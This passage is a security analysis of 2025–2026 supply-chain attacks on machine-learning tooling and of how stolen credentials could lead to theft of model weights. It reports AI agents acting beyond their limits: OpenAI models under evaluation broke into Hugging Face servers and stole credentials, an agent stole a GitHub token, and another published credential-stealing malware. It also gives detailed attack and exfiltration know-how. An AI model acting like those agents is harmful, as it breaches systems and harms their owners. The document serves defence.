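When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, another person can register the same name and recreate its repositories. Programs that request the old model by name then receive the new owner's files. Something similar can happen when an author moves a model to another account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, but whoever registers that name next can override the redirect, as Anvilogic's *Namespace Recycling Leaves Thousands of AI Projects Vulnerable* explains.

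In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran controlled tests of this attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models by name. According to HEAL Security, the researchers registered abandoned names and uploaded models with code that opened a remote command line for them when the services deployed the models. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects exposed to the same problem.

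### How many confirmed intrusions began this way

Hugging Face is the only organisation publicly known to have confirmed an intrusion that began with a malicious model or dataset repository. In July 2026 an attacker uploaded a dataset that ran code on one of its servers that automatically process datasets. The attacker then stole cloud and cluster credentials and reached several internal clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

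A later timeline, summarised by Elastic, describes two steps. First, a data file referred to other files on the server, which exposed their contents, including secrets. Then a template in the dataset's configuration ran the attacker's code. AI agents carried out the attack, and OpenAI later said the agents were its own models, which it had been evaluating. Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used and found no sign that they had altered public models.

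The fake Qwen2 models also compromised real machines, but the number is unknown and no victim has been named. Pluto Security saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. These findings are much better evidence of victims than a download count, which includes people who never allowed the code to run.

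The other cases involved working payloads and downloads but no confirmed intrusion. In one case, which JFrog found in November 2026, an AI agent had published a fake Llama model containing a credential stealer. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the malware ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload and published the agent's API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day, and JFrog found no victim other than the agent.

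### Which defence stops which attack

Loading models only from safetensors files stops malicious pickle files completely and takes little effort when the author provides both formats. It would not have stopped the fake Qwen2 models, whose payload was in Python files, or the Privacy Filter imitation, whose users ran a script themselves. For models that exist only as pickle files, PyTorch's weights-only loader gives similar protection if it can load them.

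Pinning a revision means requesting a repository's files by the identifier of an exact Git commit, which `from_pretrained` accepts as its `revision` argument. A branch name is not enough, because the branch can later point to a different commit. If someone else takes over the account, the pinned commit will normally be missing and the download will fail. Users who had pinned a revision of the GGUF models before the attacker changed the chat template would also have kept the original template. As with image digests, pinning does not help someone who pins a malicious version. If a model's configuration refers to Python files in a second repository, `revision` does not pin those files, so the user has to set `code_revision` as well.

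Scanning takes no effort from the user and removes known malware for everyone, but it is the weakest of these defences against a new payload. A clean result is especially weak evidence that custom loading code is safe, because the scanners on Hugging Face mainly inspect weights files and look for known patterns.

Loading an unfamiliar model in a sandbox, with no credentials and no network access, limits the damage even when every other check fails. A pickle file needs this only once, because a researcher can load the weights there, save them as safetensors and use the new file everywhere else. A model with custom code is harder, because the code has to run every time someone uses the model, including in training jobs that need real data. In practice, a researcher can keep the model in the sandbox, read its Python files and pin that revision, or wait until Transformers supports the architecture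 natively. An ordinary container may be too weak a sandbox, since the attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models later published a version with a container escape script.

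## Stolen tokens and cloud keys as the first stage

An ordinary research machine, unlike an empty sandbox, holds tokens, passwords and keys, and most recent malicious packages do little except copy them. Mining cryptocurrency, as the Ultralytics malware did, takes hours of computing on the victim's machine, but malware can send out a token in one request, even from a build job that lasts a minute. A stolen token still works from the attacker's computer after the victim removes the package, and if it permits publishing, the attacker can use it to hijack another package.

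Thieves use stolen credentials quickly. Martin reports that about four and a half hours after the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 appeared in October 2026, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals run models on such accounts and leave the owners to pay. Jensen and Wang report that the intruder in LiteLLM's own systems also looked mainly for keys to model providers.

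Other attackers sell the data they steal. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by the threat intelligence company SOCRadar, describes a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of compressed data from the March 2026 attacks. It also reports that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from the same group.

### What each credential opens

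Datadog Security Labs analyzed one package worm and found that it contained a list of more than 100 sensitive file paths, including the standard locations of cloud, SSH and Kubernetes credentials. (Kubernetes is software that runs containers across many machines.) The table lists the default locations of the credentials that a machine learning researcher is likely to have.

| Credential | Where it usually sits | What it opens | How long it works |
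|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face token | `.cache/huggingface` in the home directory, or an environment variable | Private models and datasets; with write permission, also the power to replace them | Until someone revokes it |
| Weights & Biases key | `.netrc`, or an environment variable | Experiment records, and any datasets and model files stored with them | Until someone deletes it |
| GitHub token | Settings of GitHub's command-line tool, the system's password store, or saved Git passwords | Private code and, with enough rights, build pipelines | Personal tokens until an expiry date, if the owner set one; a pipeline job's own token until the job ends |
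| Package-publishing token | `.pypirc` for PyPI, `.npmrc` for npm, or the secrets of a build pipeline | New releases under a genuine package's name | PyPI tokens until someone revokes them; npm tokens with publishing rights for at most 90 days |
| Cloud key | `.aws`, `.azure` or `.config/gcloud` | Storage, machines and hosted AI models, depending on the account's rights | Access keys until someone revokes them; temporary credentials for hours |
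| Kubernetes credential | `.kube/config`, or a file inside each running container | Jobs, stored secrets and sometimes the whole cluster | From about an hour to a year or more, depending on the cluster |
| SSH key | `.ssh` | Other machines and Git repositories | Until someone removes the matching public key from every server |
| Model API key | Environment variables and `.env` files | Paid use of a model, and sometimes stored files | Until someone revokes it |

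Most of these credentials have no expiry date unless the user sets one. Researchers prefer this because a training job may run for weeks and has to save its results at the end. A token's permissions matter as much as its lifetime. A read-only Hugging Face token exposes private models, while one with write permission lets a thief put malicious files into a model that other people load.

### How a security scanner exposed other companies' secrets

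In March 2026 attackers used successive sets of stolen credentials to reach new projects. The first was Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner. Poisoned container images were only part of that attack. SOCRadar traces the attack to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger and stole a privileged GitHub token. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the intruder may have seen some of the new ones.

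On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access. Projects run Trivy in their build pipelines through shared steps called actions, which they usually request by tag. TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 tags of Trivy's main action, and all seven of a second one, to malicious code. It also released a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4.

Any pipeline that ran the scanner also ran a credential stealer. GitHub hides secrets in its logs, but Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how the malicious actions read them from the memory of the process running the job. If the malware could not reach its server, it used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository and uploaded the stolen data there, encrypted. According to Trend Micro, the real scan then ran and printed its normal output, so the job looked successful.

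Within a day of the theft, on 20 March, the group began using stolen npm tokens to publish malicious versions of npm packages. By 23 March it had also compromised tools from Checkmarx, another security company, and on 24 March it compromised LiteLLM.

### Two LiteLLM releases, thirteen minutes apart

LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code was in `proxy_server.py` and ran only if a program loaded that module.

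Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 with the same code and an added .pth file, so the malware also ran whenever Python started. This widened the attack, because many people have LiteLLM installed without knowing it. SOCRadar lists DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI, OpenHands and Arize Phoenix among the AI tools that can install it as a dependency. A researcher who used MLflow only to record experiments could have had credentials stolen by running an unrelated script.

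The wider trigger also led to the malware's discovery. The .pth file started a second Python process to steal credentials. That process read the same .pth file as it started and launched a third, and so on, until machines ran out of memory. Engineers investigating the crashes found the malicious package.

The malware collected SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, pipeline secrets and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them with a new AES key, then encrypted that key with the attackers' public RSA key, so only the attackers could read the data. It sent the data to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a background service that regularly checked another server for more code to run. The service was named sysmon, which sounds like a system monitor.

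### The attempt to spread through Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods and normally gives each pod a token to communicate with the cluster. When the LiteLLM malware found a token, it tried to read the secrets stored for every project on the cluster. It then tried to start a privileged pod on every machine, with that machine's whole disk mounted. If this worked, one infected container gave the attackers control of all the machines, including any that held checkpoints.

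The attempt's success depended on the token's rights. By default, Kubernetes doesn't let an ordinary pod's token read other projects' secrets or start privileged pods, but administrators often grant extra rights so that a tool can launch jobs. Datadog Security Labs describes the technique but doesn't name a cluster where it succeeded.

### How accounts of the Trivy link differ

Nearly everyone agrees that the attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, but accounts differ on how the Trivy compromise led to it. LiteLLM wrote that it believed the compromise came from the Trivy scanner in its pipeline. It suspected that the attackers had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account and uploaded the packages without going through the pipeline. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) instead implies that the compromised scanner inserted malicious code during LiteLLM's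 build.

The evidence for a direct upload is stronger. Legit Security's *When Your Scanner Becomes the Weapon* reports that LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without pinning a version, and that the malicious scanner stole the project's PyPI publishing token. It quotes LiteLLM's co-founder Krish Dholakia confirming that the attackers got the token this way. They used it five days later.

The sources also disagree about where the theft happened. Legit Security places it on GitHub Actions and describes the malware searching the job's memory to get around GitHub's masking of secrets. LiteLLM says everything was running on CircleCI, a different build service, in a shared environment. Boost Security points to Dholakia's GitHub account as the place from which the attackers moved on. CircleCI said in its *Reminder* to customers that it had found no sign of a compromise in its own systems.

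LiteLLM's maintainers are the most likely to know where its jobs ran. If the publishing token was an environment variable in the same job as the scanner, the malware could have read it directly. The memory search may then be a detail carried over from the attack on Trivy's GitHub actions.

### Telnyx

On 27 March, malicious versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 of telnyx, a library for making phone calls and sending messages from a program, appeared on PyPI. The malware ran on import and downloaded a sound file with a second program hidden in the audio data. That program stole credentials and encrypted them with the same public key that the LiteLLM malware used.

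The shared key is good evidence that the same group was responsible, since only the holder of the matching private key can read the stolen data. It doesn't prove that the group got into Telnyx with a token stolen through LiteLLM, because a token stolen through Trivy a few days earlier would also have worked.

### How many organisations lost credentials

In August 2026 the threat intelligence company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines. It based the estimate on files that the malware had apparently collected. According to CPO Magazine, CloudSEK warned that the figures "describe reconstructed exposure", not confirmed break-ins. SOCRadar describes the 434,000 as captured files rather than pipelines, and one pipeline can produce many files.

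Most of the loss probably came through Trivy and the attacks that followed it, although headlines called the incident the LiteLLM attack. SOCRadar analysed 2,188 organisations in the data, and for 95% of them the first record dates from before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, eighteen minutes after the malicious Trivy build.

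SOCRadar rated only 56% of its matches as high confidence. A match means that a file seems to come from an organisation's systems, but doesn't show that anyone used the credentials in it. Counts of secrets can also mislead, since one entry has 3,459 in six files.

The evidence is stronger for at least one large theft. CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, concluded with high confidence that attackers entered a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy stage of the attack. They took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

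### PyTorch Lightning and malware that publishes itself

PyTorch Lightning is a library that handles the routine parts of a training script, such as saving checkpoints and using several GPUs. It tends to be installed on machines that also have access to training data and cloud keys. On 30 April 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, containing malware that stole tokens and used them to spread.

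A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. A package worm searches an infected machine for publishing tokens, adds itself to the packages those tokens control, and releases new versions of them. Anyone who installs an infected version may pass the worm on. A worm that starts in a Python package can spread to npm or GitHub if the researcher's machine also holds tokens for those services.

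Snyk's *Bun based stealer hits SAP cap js mbt npm packages* examined a related case from the day before, in which four packages from the software company SAP contained malware. The malware recognised npm tokens by their format and checked each one's permissions with npm. It kept the tokens that could publish without a second login factor, listed the packages they gave access to, and uploaded altered copies.

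Researchers disagreed about whether that worm had spread by itself. StepSecurity found the same loader file in all four packages and took this as proof that the malware was acting autonomously. But an attacker who uploaded the four packages by hand would also have left identical files. Snyk confirmed that the malware contained code for spreading, but knew of no fifth infected package when it published its analysis.

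The npm attack that followed the Trivy compromise had wider reach. TeamPCP used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of every package those tokens controlled (Likhith, 2026). Datadog Security Labs counted 28 packages from one publisher and 16 from another. The worm raised each version number slightly and kept the original description, so each new release looked like a routine fix.

Two-factor login does not reliably stop attackers who have stolen a token, because the token often works without the second factor, as it did at LiteLLM in October. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* notes that all of TanStack's maintainers had two-factor login, and counts the attack as the fifth wave from the Shai-Hulud family of malware in eight months.

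### Tokens that people leak themselves

Attackers can also find working tokens without malware, because developers publish them by accident. In late 2023 Bar Lanyado and his colleagues at Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens and tested the ones they found. They reported 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, and 655 of them had write permission. Some would have let a stranger alter widely used models, including Meta's Llama 2. Hugging Face has since changed its tokens, so these counts are mainly of historical interest.

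In November 2025 Wiz searched GitHub for leaked secrets from the 50 private AI companies on a Forbes list, and found verified secrets from 65% of them. Its search included deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal accounts, which ordinary scans miss. One Hugging Face token gave access to about a thousand private models, and leaked Weights & Biases keys exposed training data. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings to the companies either reached no one or got no answer.

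SOCRadar's 2026 data came from malware, so its rates are not comparable with these. OpenAI keys appeared for 157 of the 2,188 organisations (7%), Amazon cloud keys for 321 (15%), and private keys, such as those for SSH, for 481 (22%). Keys for AI services were common but not the most common, so a lab that replaced only those would have left much of the stolen access in place.

### Why a stolen token outlives the clean-up

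Uninstalling a malicious package doesn't disable the tokens an attacker has already copied. Creating a new token may not help either, because many services let the old one keep working beside it. Someone has to revoke the old token so that the service refuses it. The security company GitGuardian reported in 2025 that 70% of the valid secrets it had found in public code in 2022 still worked.

Someone used an unrevoked token to copy about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a French security company. According to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026), the malicious TanStack packages appeared on 11 May 2026, and CrowdSec believes one of them infected the laptop of an employee who was about to leave. The company removed his other access when he left but kept his GitHub account open so he could finish some work. On 22 May someone copied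 the repositories with a token from that account. CrowdSec closed the account three days later but learned of the theft only after the code appeared on a forum on 16 September.

The stolen code included data science scripts, models and the thresholds CrowdSec uses to decide which internet addresses to block. CrowdSec says the thief changed no code and did not reach its servers or databases. The link to TanStack is probable but has not been publicly proven. CrowdSec found no trace of the token in the logs it could check, but it says GitHub's support staff traced the token's history and confirmed the suspicion. CrowdSec did not say which package infected the laptop.

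An organisation therefore cannot rely on its logs to decide which tokens to revoke. Attackers also delete records deliberately. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that in October the intruder at LiteLLM took only minutes to delete the two workflow runs used to steal engineers' tokens. It is safer to revoke every credential the infected process could read. Datadog Security Labs advise starting with those that can publish code, change build pipelines, read shared secrets or create cloud machines, because an attacker can use them to gain more access.

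Replacing credentials too early can also fail, because an intruder who still has access to the place where new tokens are stored can steal those too. This may be what happened at Aqua Security in March. Responders should create new credentials on a clean machine and keep them off the infected one until it has been rebuilt. They should also clear package caches. SOCRadar warns that uv's cache can survive a rebuild and reinstall the malicious file.

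### Malware that reacts to revocation

The usual first step after a theft is to revoke the stolen tokens immediately. Malware in version 0.5.144 of tensorlake, published in October 2026, was designed to make this risky. Tensorlake is a JavaScript library for a cloud service that runs AI agents and their sandboxes. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes a monitor that repeatedly checked whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, the monitor ran code supplied by the attacker, which was likely to be destructive.

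Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, states more firmly that the monitor deletes the user's home directory. The article misdates Shai-Hulud's first appearance, so its details need some caution, but the behaviour has a precedent. Semgrep's *TanStack Router Packages Hit by Mini Shai-Hulud TheBeautifulSandsOfTime Supply Chain Attack* reports that malware from the TanStack attack in May carried a warning that revoking the token would wipe the token owner's computer. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that the May monitor checked the token every 60 seconds, deleted the home directory if the token had stopped working, and shut itself down after 24 hours.

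Losing a home directory can be serious for a researcher. Many clusters keep home directories on shared storage, so files deleted on one machine disappear from all of them, and any code, results or checkpoints without a backup are lost.

Cross advises disconnecting the infected machine from the network, then stopping the monitor, and only then revoking tokens. Shutting the machine down, or freezing it if it is virtual, is safer still, because a badly written monitor might mistake a lost connection for a revoked token. However, a shutdown destroys evidence in memory.

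Waiting is risky because thieves may try stolen cloud keys within hours. According to The Hacker News, however, the monitor checks only the GitHub token. A responder can therefore revoke the cloud, Hugging Face and publishing credentials immediately from another machine, and delay revoking the GitHub token for the few minutes it takes to stop the infected machine. If nobody can find every infected machine quickly and the token gives write access to an organisation's code, revoking it anyway is probably the smaller risk, especially if there are recent backups.

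The tensorlake malware could also return after a clean-up. It wrote settings files into code repositories so it would run again when someone opened the project in VS Code or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A researcher who rebuilt the machine and then downloaded the same repository could have their new tokens stolen too, unless someone had removed those files first.

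## From a compromised machine to model weights

An attacker with access to a developer's home directory would still need a second stage to steal a large model from a company. In that stage, the attacker would use stolen credentials to find the weights and copy them out.

### What an attacker needs

To steal model weights through a compromised machine, an attacker needs code running on that machine, an identity that other systems accept, permission to read the weights where they are stored, and a way to move very large files out before anyone stops the transfer. Denying the attacker any one of these prevents theft by this route.

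A malicious package gives an attacker access to the machine that runs it, and how useful that access is depends on the machine. A researcher's workstation often has a login to the research cluster and a key to its storage, while a web developer's laptop may hold publishing tokens but have no access to the cluster.

The attacker usually impersonates the user with a stolen token, key or login session, which stops working when it expires or someone revokes it. If every login also requires a physical security key, a copied password alone isn't enough to log in from another machine. But malware still running on the user's machine can act through sessions that are already open.

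Even with a valid credential, an attacker can't read the weights if the account lacks permission or if the storage accepts connections only from certain machines. These restrictions are weak in research because people who train models have to read and write checkpoints. If a training job imports a malicious package, the attacker's code already runs under an account that can open the checkpoints, so it doesn't need to steal a credential.

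To keep an attacker from sending the weights out, a company can restrict which outside addresses its cluster may contact and how much data may leave. These limits don't help if the weights are in cloud storage that accepts a valid key from anywhere, because the download never crosses the company's own network. Private models on Hugging Face have the same weakness, so if a small lab keeps its models there, an attacker with a stolen token may need only a single download to get the weights.

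### How long a large model takes to copy

Typical package malware takes far too little data to steal a large model's weights. The torchtriton malware of December 2022, for example, could take at most about 100 megabytes from the home directory, based on the limits PyTorch reported on the number and size of files. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 20,000 times as much.

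DNS lookups were also far too slow for moving two terabytes out. A 100-kilobyte file needed roughly 2,100 lookups, so two terabytes would need about 42 billion, which would take sixteen months at a thousand lookups a second.

However, the malware's author chose these limits. A package can upload any file its user can read, over an ordinary web connection if the network allows one, and the upload time then depends on bandwidth. Sending two terabytes takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, a typical speed for a small office, and about 27 minutes from a data-centre server with a 10-gigabit connection.

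| Data | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torchtriton's maximum from the home directory | 100 megabytes | 8 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 16 gigabytes | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |
| Model with 70 billion parameters | 140 gigabytes | 3.1 hours | 1.9 minutes |
| Model with a trillion parameters | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 27 minutes |

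Real transfers are slower, because other traffic shares the connection and the storage at either end may not keep up. Even so, size protects only the largest models, and only on slow or closely monitored connections. An attacker could copy a model with 8 billion parameters from a small office within an hour.

The second stage also does not always need a human operator. The malicious releases of Microsoft's durabletask package in May 2026 downloaded what StepSecurity calls a modular cloud intrusion framework, with separate collectors for each major cloud provider. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft's durabletask package on PyPi Compromised. Mini Shai Hulud attacks again... again!*, a short summary of the attack, the malware could spread to other Amazon cloud machines and to containers on a Kubernetes cluster. Malware that spreads this way could reach a machine that holds checkpoints without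 anyone directing it there. The targets named in the summary are credentials, including those in the settings of AI development tools, rather than model files.

### Grafana Labs: one missed credential

The best-documented second stage took place at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software and does not develop large AI models. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), malware from the TanStack attack ran on its build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May 2026 and stole credentials. Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed were affected but missed one belonging to an automated GitHub account.

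Someone used that account on the morning of 14 May and began copying repositories at 13:28, almost three days after the malware first ran. They copied all of Grafana Labs' repositories, public and private, and published a ransom demand the following evening. The company refused to pay. Its security team learned of the demand at 08:30 on 16 May and by 19:33 had suspended all the credentials it knew to be affected.

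The thief therefore had 43 hours before the security team knew anything, and 54 hours before it cut off access. Those 54 hours would have been enough to copy a two-terabyte model, which takes 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. Grafana Labs had no such model to lose, and an account for code repositories might not have given access to the storage where an AI company keeps one.

The company also found out because of the ransom demand. Someone who stole a model to use it quietly would have no reason to demand a ransom, and might have kept access for much longer.

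Grafana Labs then hired Mandiant, Google's incident response company, and gave it access to its logs. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public or production code. Grafana Labs itself concluded that nobody had reached customers' production systems, and it reports that Mandiant's work corroborated its investigation. This is stronger evidence than most victims offer, though it came after a month of work that included reviewing 280 GitHub applications and scanning 1,200 repositories.

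### OpenAI's two incidents

Dependency attacks hit OpenAI twice in six weeks. On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), one of the company's automated jobs downloaded and ran the malicious version 1.14.1. The job signed OpenAI's Mac applications and had access to the signing certificate. A thief could use that certificate to make malware look like a genuine OpenAI application.

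OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the certificate became available, but replaced the certificate anyway. It attributed the incident to a configuration error in the job, which referred to outside code by a movable tag and had no waiting period for new packages.

OpenAI then began introducing waiting periods and other controls, but these had not reached everyone when the TanStack attack came on 11 May. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that two employees' devices still lacked the settings that would have blocked the malicious package. The attackers used the infected devices to access some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could open, and took what OpenAI describes as limited credential material.

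Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's applications. OpenAI replaced the certificates too, as a precaution, but did not say whether the attackers had copied them. It found no misuse of the stolen credentials, no further access by the attackers, and no evidence that they had compromised its intellectual property, which would include its model weights.

This is the closest a publicly described package attack has come to a leading developer's models, although by OpenAI's account it was still not close. The attackers had code on two machines and an identity with access to source repositories. Nothing suggests that they reached a research cluster or the storage for weights. It is unknown whether the two employees' accounts could have given them access to either.

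This account comes from OpenAI itself, which hired an outside forensics firm but did not name the firm or quote its findings in the statement. OpenAI published the statement only two days after the attack, when Grafana Labs still believed it had replaced every stolen credential. However, OpenAI admitted that its new protections were incomplete, and it replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories instead of trying to identify which ones the attackers had seen.

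### Mistral AI and the code offered for sale

The TanStack attack hit Mistral AI, and the company's own packages carried the malware. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to a developer's device and reported no impact on its wider infrastructure. It closed its investigation on 14 May, three days after the first malicious packages appeared.

Within days of the attack, an account using the name of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attacks, offered to sell Mistral's internal repositories. According to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, the seller advertised about five gigabytes of files from training and inference projects, but no public evidence then showed that they were genuine.

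TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that Mistral later acknowledged a break-in to its code management system but said the data was not part of its core code. Mistral also said its research and testing environments were not compromised, according to the security vendor GajShield.

The attackers did get into a system that held code, but the only evidence of how much they took and how valuable it was is their own advertisement and Mistral's denial. Five gigabytes is too small for a large model, though a small model stored at low precision would fit. The seller advertised repositories, not weights. Training code can still help someone steal weights later, because it often contains the names of storage locations and sometimes passwords.

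### Mercor and the four terabytes

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) described Mercor as the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the malicious LiteLLM releases (Nolan, 2026).

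Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) wrongly calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool" when describing the cause. That description fits Trivy, the scanner that attackers had poisoned five days earlier. The notice may only be carelessly worded, but Mercor could also have lost its first credentials through Trivy.

Lapsus$, an older extortion group, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks this total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The article presents the total as Mercor's own finding, but Nolan reports it as a claim by Lapsus$. The article also gives the wrong date for the LiteLLM releases.

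If the claim is true, the thieves moved four terabytes, twice as much data as a trillion-parameter model contains. News of the claim came on 31 March, a week after the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. Moving that much data in seven days requires an average of only about 53 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. Videos and databases are easier to reach than a leading lab's weights, but the case suggests that criminals are willing to move terabytes and that a victim may not stop them in time.

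No report suggests that the data included a customer's weights, which a supplier of training data such as Mercor would not normally have. The customers were worried that their training methods had been exposed. According to The Next Web, the breach may have revealed how they select and label data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated without stopping its projects.

Mercor finished its investigation in June. teiss reports that Mandiant and the security company Latacora helped. Mercor (2026) said the effect on customers' information was "very limited" because many of them use their own platforms, and that all the leading labs had since increased their work with it. Mercor has an interest in reassuring its customers, and it shared its detailed findings with each of them privately. That the labs gave it more work is some evidence that they were satisfied, though they may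 also have had few alternatives.

### TeamPCP: credentials for extortion and resale

TeamPCP is loosely organised. A Google analyst cited in Krebs's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) describes it as a community of skilled individuals around one central figure. The group appeared in late 2025 and made money by extorting its victims. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation issued an alert about it in July 2026. ThaiCERT's *FBI Warns TeamPCP Compromised Developer Tools to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) summarises the alert as a warning about stolen credentials.

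In May the group offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever carried out the largest attack with its Shai-Hulud worm. It scored entries by how often people downloaded the compromised packages, which rewards attacks on popular libraries regardless of who uses them. Someone after a particular company's weights would do better to compromise an obscure package that the company's researchers install.

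The group also planned to buy any useful access that contestants obtained, according to the security company Dataminr, which Krebs quotes. This trade makes an indiscriminate attack more dangerous to an AI lab, because a thief who doesn't know what a researcher's key opens can sell it to someone who does. Grafana Labs' timeline likewise lists the attackers who stole its credential separately from the one who demanded money.

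TeamPCP values source code. Krebs reports that the group claimed to have copied at least 3,800 repositories from GitHub in May, after a GitHub developer installed an infected extension. As at OpenAI, the attack started with the access available from an employee's machine.

Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in August 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that they face 14 charges between them, including unauthorised modification of data and handling the proceeds of crime. Police allege that they were "principal participants" and received payment in cryptocurrency. No court had yet tested the allegations.

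According to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*, police estimate that the campaign may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. Across all victims, 300 gigabytes is less than a sixth of the size of a trillion-parameter model. But that figure is a minimum, and it probably leaves out what the group's partners took later, since Lapsus$ claims to have taken far more from Mercor alone.

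A police commander said at a press conference that organisations of all sizes across the globe had been infected (Australian Federal Police, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, 2026). Vicens reports in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* that some of the victims later faced extortion. This fits a group that infected as many companies as it could and then looked for ways to make money from them.

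The attacks continued after the arrests. Malicious versions of LiteLLM and Microsoft's Agent Framework appeared in October and November. The source code of one version of Shai-Hulud has been public since May, so other groups can use it without TeamPCP.

### North Korean groups: cryptocurrency

Google attributes the attack on Axios, the library that reached OpenAI's signing job, to North Korea. The Hacker News (2026) quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying that North Korean hackers have historically used such attacks to steal cryptocurrency. Larsen, in *UNC1069 and the Axios Supply Chain Attack*, bases the attribution on an updated version of a backdoor that UNC1069 had used before, and on overlaps in the servers that controlled it.

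Amazon independently reached a similar view and also considers the motive financial. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links the Axios attack with medium confidence to earlier attacks on the JavaScript packages debug, chalk and typo-crypto. In every case except typo-crypto, the attackers gained access by deceiving a trusted maintainer.

Because few people downloaded typo-crypto, Amazon thinks it was a rehearsal. Its malicious code ran only when the program received an input that began with a particular number, so it did nothing in normal use. Amazon has also seen malware from various attackers check usernames, machine names and company domains before it runs, to avoid detection by security researchers. An attacker targeting one AI lab could use the same checks to run malware only on that lab's machines.

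The Axios attack was much broader. The malicious versions were online for about three hours, and Wiz found them in roughly 3% of the environments it scanned, according to *North Korean hackers implicated in major supply chain attack* (2026), by the unrelated news site Axios. OpenAI was probably one of many companies that happened to use the library.

### Has anyone stolen weights this way?

No public report confirms that anyone stole a leading AI developer's model weights in an attack that began with a malicious package. The published accounts of TeamPCP and the North Korean groups also don't show any of them searching for weights.

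In the closest case, attackers stole CrowdSec repositories that held models as well as code, probably through a TanStack package. The models detected attacks and were small enough to keep with the source code. The case shows that when a company stores code and models in the same place, an attacker who steals one also gets the other.

Criminals would find stolen weights hard to use or sell. Running a trillion-parameter model takes expensive hardware, and a company that bought a stolen model would risk exposure as soon as it offered it to customers. A stolen API key gives immediate use of a leading model without that hardware. Extortion is a more plausible motive for stealing weights. The thieves who demanded money for Grafana Labs' code could have made the same threat with a model, and could probably have asked for far more.

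Criminals also tend to advertise what they have. TeamPCP and its partners offered or threatened to leak source code, databases and identity documents, often within days. Many AI companies lost credentials in 2026, and a criminal group that obtained a famous model would probably have tried to sell it or demanded a ransom, and the theft would have become known. The lack of any such offer is fairly good evidence that these groups did not get a leading lab's weights, though a victim could have paid to keep a theft quiet.

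The same silence is much weaker evidence about governments. A state that wanted a model for its own use would not advertise the theft. The publicly known attacks are also disproportionately the ones that were easy to notice. Many were discovered because of mistakes a state could avoid, such as malware that crashed machines or a demand for money.

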